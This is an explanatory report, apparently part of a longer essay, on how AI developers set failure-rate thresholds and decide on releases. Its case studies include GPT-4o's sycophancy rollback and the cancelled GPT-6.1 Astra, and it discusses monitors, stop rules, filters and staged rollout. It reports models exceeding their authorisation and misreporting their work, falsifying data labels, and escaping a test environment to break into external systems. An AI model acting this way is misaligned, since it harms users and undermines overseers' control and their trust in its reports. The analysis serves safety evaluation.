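Numerical limits can make small lapses easier to identify. Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months, and in an October 2024 review, included in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late. Nobody could have identified that lapse if the policy had required only "regular" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. That may well be true, but the change also shows how easily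 a company can loosen its own limits.

Anthropic now argues that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. The 2024 review also supports this argument. The old policy had called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in model scale, but Anthropic's tests in one area weren't designed to establish such a buffer, and its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

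Requiring developers only to make a strong argument has the opposite weakness, as Anthropic recognises, because they may disagree widely about what counts as strong. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. By February 2026, the company was also finding that ruling out that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

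A failure rate is also easy to manipulate because it depends on the test set. Suppose a model answers eight of 100 difficult restricted queries, which fails a 5% limit. If the developer adds 100 easy queries that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and the same model passes. A developer could do this innocently, by adding queries it thinks are more realistic. AI Lab Watch calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. This objection is to weak limits on a poorly specified test, and a fixed test set with stated jailbreaks and a sample size would answer much of it.

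OpenAI has recently argued for a series of shared numerical limits on model capability. Under a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each limit. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

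InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code, and this removes much of the advantage a number has over a judgement.

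One part of the proposal could eventually produce a failure-rate threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first capability limit to focus on *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Suppose developers agreed that a monitor must catch at least 99% of planted sabotage attempts. A drop from 99% to 98.9% could then block a release, so the developers would also have to agree on how many attempts to plant and how to treat chance error.

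Even a well-designed numerical threshold doesn't bind a company that can rewrite its own policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some readers, but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. xAI's limits lasted less than a year. A regulator or an independent auditor could hold a company to a limit for longer, but European and American rules don't yet give them a limit to enforce.

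## When has a rare behaviour stopped a release, and what else has been done?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model before release. It made both decisions because of how the models behaved, but gave no failure rate for either in its public explanations. OpenAI released a third model, GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, and some of that model's failure rates are public.

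### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised virtually any idea and supported delusions.

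OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

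The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of model behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

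A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have changed the decision. If users prefer flattery, testing ten times as many of them only measures that preference more precisely.

The reversal was quick because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. The company watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

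OpenAI then changed its launch process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early trials, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Under these rules, a few testers' unease can stop a release without any statistical test. That would have helped in this case, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applies the rules consistently.

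The case is weak evidence about rare failures. OpenAI didn't say how often the updated model was sycophantic, but users noticed within days, so the behaviour was probably common.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

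Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. The model also sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. Neither Jain's statement nor the press reports said how often any of this happened.

The model had improved in another way, giving up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet, but the file is locked. A lazy agent stops without looking for a permitted way to continue, while an overeager one finds a colleague's password and unlocks the file. The second agent would score higher on a test that counts only finished tasks, so a developer can raise a model's main scores while making it worse at respecting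 limits.

OpenAI evidently didn't require a model to be free of misbehaviour before release. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which caused unintended harm, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 3.0% of a set of deliberately difficult workplace tasks. GPT-6.1 may have caused harm more often, or its failures may have been more serious.

After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that the company didn't say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 internally.

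Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. The launch came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new models had regressions too. OpenAI rated both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to its summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An agent with this fault might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that two of the checks wouldn't run.

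That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have judged it tolerable without the tendency to exceed permissions. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no GPT-6.1 rates to compare. thezvi is also unimpressed by the similar scores, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He therefore sees merely matching the previous model's scores as a decline.

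The GPT-6.2 models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. It also tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, which made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

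### GPT-6 Astra's release conditions

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra mainly because of its capabilities. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company slowed development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

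Further tests supported the suspicion. Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several conditions:

- It initially limited advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.
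- Accounts that it considers higher-risk get refusals on a broader range of cyber requests.
- A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue.
- Before employees could use Astra models as coding agents, the models had to pass alignment tests that could block their use, followed by a period of restricted deployment.

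OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Astra was released even though testing had measured a rare misbehaviour. In Apollo Research's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how false labels would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so by the rule of three the rate under those conditions is below about 0.015%. The 0.17% rate is almost the same as Kadadekar's flip rate for batching, but it is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that looked only for regressions would have had no reason to stop the release, even though Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person who asked follow-up questions.

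OpenAI accepted a similar rate for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time on the planted-target test, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Seven violations per 10,000 runs could be serious for a model this good at breaking into computers. OpenAI initially limited access to selected security teams and partners, and monitored the model continuously.

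### What these cases leave out

A developer can't infer a maximum acceptable failure rate from these decisions. OpenAI published no rate for the two models it stopped or withdrew, and the rates above are for models it released. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber also did better than their predecessors on these tests, so their results don't show how large a regression OpenAI would accept.

The sample of public cases is also tiny and unrepresentative. Developers train many versions that they never ship, and they rarely announce that one failed a safety test. The first public report of GPT-6.1's cancellation came from a newspaper. If a team finds a 0.1-point regression and fixes it within days, the public is unlikely to hear of it. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent large, embarrassing problems. Rare faults can also persist without stopping a release, as calculator hacking did from GPT-5.1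 to GPT-5.4.

The cases also don't show whether blocking was right. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 would have done to its users, or how much they lost by waiting seven weeks for its successor. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions a decision to release, arguing that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to be aligned.

Even published rates can differ between sources. For the test with planted targets, OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacks as 55.4%, and its earlier post gives 56%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. The settings may have differed, since the 55.4% applies to the highest level of reasoning. All three sources give Astra's rate as zero, so the conclusion doesn't change.

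### Removing the cause

A developer that knows why a regression occurs can sometimes fix the cause instead of blocking the release. It can fix flips caused by batching, for example, by using the batch-invariant kernels that eliminated every flip in Kadadekar's retest.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published batch-invariant kernels in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and measured how much they slow a model down. A server with one graphics processor took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies from Qwen3-8B with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard kernels, so an operator would need roughly 1.6 times as many processors to serve the same traffic. The software was new and not fully optimised, so the slowdown may since have shrunk.

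That is a lot of extra computing for ordinary chat, especially since the kernels don't make replies safer on average. The operator could instead send only suspicious requests to a batch-invariant server. If a classifier flags 1% of traffic, the extra computing is about 0.6%.

A developer could also use the kernels only in testing. With batching noise gone from both versions, any remaining flips are more likely to come from the new model, and the test needs fewer prompts. But if the product uses standard kernels, someone should still run a smaller test under the conditions users will get.

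### Filters and confirmation rules

When the cause is unknown or too expensive to remove, a developer can try to catch the failures. A filter must be very accurate if harmful requests are rare. On the imaginary service with a billion messages a day, the candidate gives about 20,300 unsafe responses a day, of which 290 are new. A filter that catches 90% of all the unsafe responses stops about 18,300 a day. If it also wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, it interrupts a million legitimate conversations a day, or about 55 for every unsafe response it stops. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

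For agents, a simpler safeguard is a rule that the model must ask before it takes certain actions. OpenAI tested its confirmation policy on the difficult workplace tasks:

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
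| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's failures but only about an eighth of Astra's, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. Astra had probably already learned to ask in the cases where the policy helps most. A developer therefore has to test a safeguard with each new model, because it may not remove the same share of failures as it did with the old one.

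### Monitoring with a stop rule

A monitor prevents little harm if people argue for hours about what an alert means. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI set in August 2026 to decide in advance when staff should pause training or testing of its most capable models. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

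OpenAI tested the system on records of the July attack in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that attack, so it should do well on that example.

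A harder test came with a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but by Mint's account the run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. That is roughly two hours longer than the rule allows, unless the reviewers had first judged the alert harmless. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

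ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This helps only once someone has decided to stop the model. OpenAI's September guidelines include a more direct remedy, an alert that automatically pauses the run while it calls a person, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

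The same idea applies to a released model. A rollback trigger should specify in advance which failures count, how many are too many, over what period, and who has to act. OpenAI's rule is triggered by a single event, which suits a security breach. The old version also produces milder failures, so for those a developer needs a trigger based on how many occur.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. Adversarial tests don't show this, as OpenAI acknowledged in a December 2026 post summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

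Suppose the new version has a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, about 300,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a 1% rollout, the whole service handles about 30 million conversations by the time the new version has handled 300,000. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, both numbers double.

One failure doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may fail just as often. Suppose the old version also fails once in 100,000 conversations, which the developer can measure on the other 99% of users. If the new version is no worse, a million conversations would produce about ten failures. The developer could decide in advance to roll back if the new version reaches 16. If the failure rate hasn't changed, this causes a needless rollback about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, it triggers a rollback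 84% of the time. The count can only go up, so the developer can roll back as soon as it reaches 16 without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

The time this takes depends on the size of the service:

| Conversations a day | In a 1% rollout | Time to 300,000 | Time to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 30 days | 100 days |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 3 days | 10 days |
| 100 million | 1 million | 7 hours | 1 day |

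If the rate has doubled, a million conversations produce about ten extra failures. Giving the new version to everyone for the same period would produce about 1,000.

This check would miss a much smaller regression. In the batching example, unsafe responses rise by only 1.5%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.5 billion messages on the new version, or nearly five months of a 1% rollout on a service with a billion messages a day. A rollout also detects only the problems that the developer measures. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a small rollout, and it missed the sycophancy because it measured what users liked.

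Staged rollout works by letting some failures happen, so it suits harms that are mild, quick to appear and reversible, such as an insulting poem. A ten-day trial could miss emotional dependence on a chatbot, which may take months to develop. Staged rollout is unsuitable for catching instructions for a nerve agent, because even one usable recipe is too many and nobody can take it back. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could also do lasting damage before monitoring detects the first failure.

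The most severe harms are also too rare for a small rollout to detect. In the earlier nerve-agent example, the candidate gives out three extra recipes per billion conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% rollout would have to run for about 27 years to have a 95% chance of producing at least one extra recipe.

A random 1% rollout also doesn't keep a dangerous ability away from a determined attacker. If the service assigns accounts at random, someone who opens 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting the new version on at least one. OpenAI instead chose who would get access first to Astra's advanced cyber functions.
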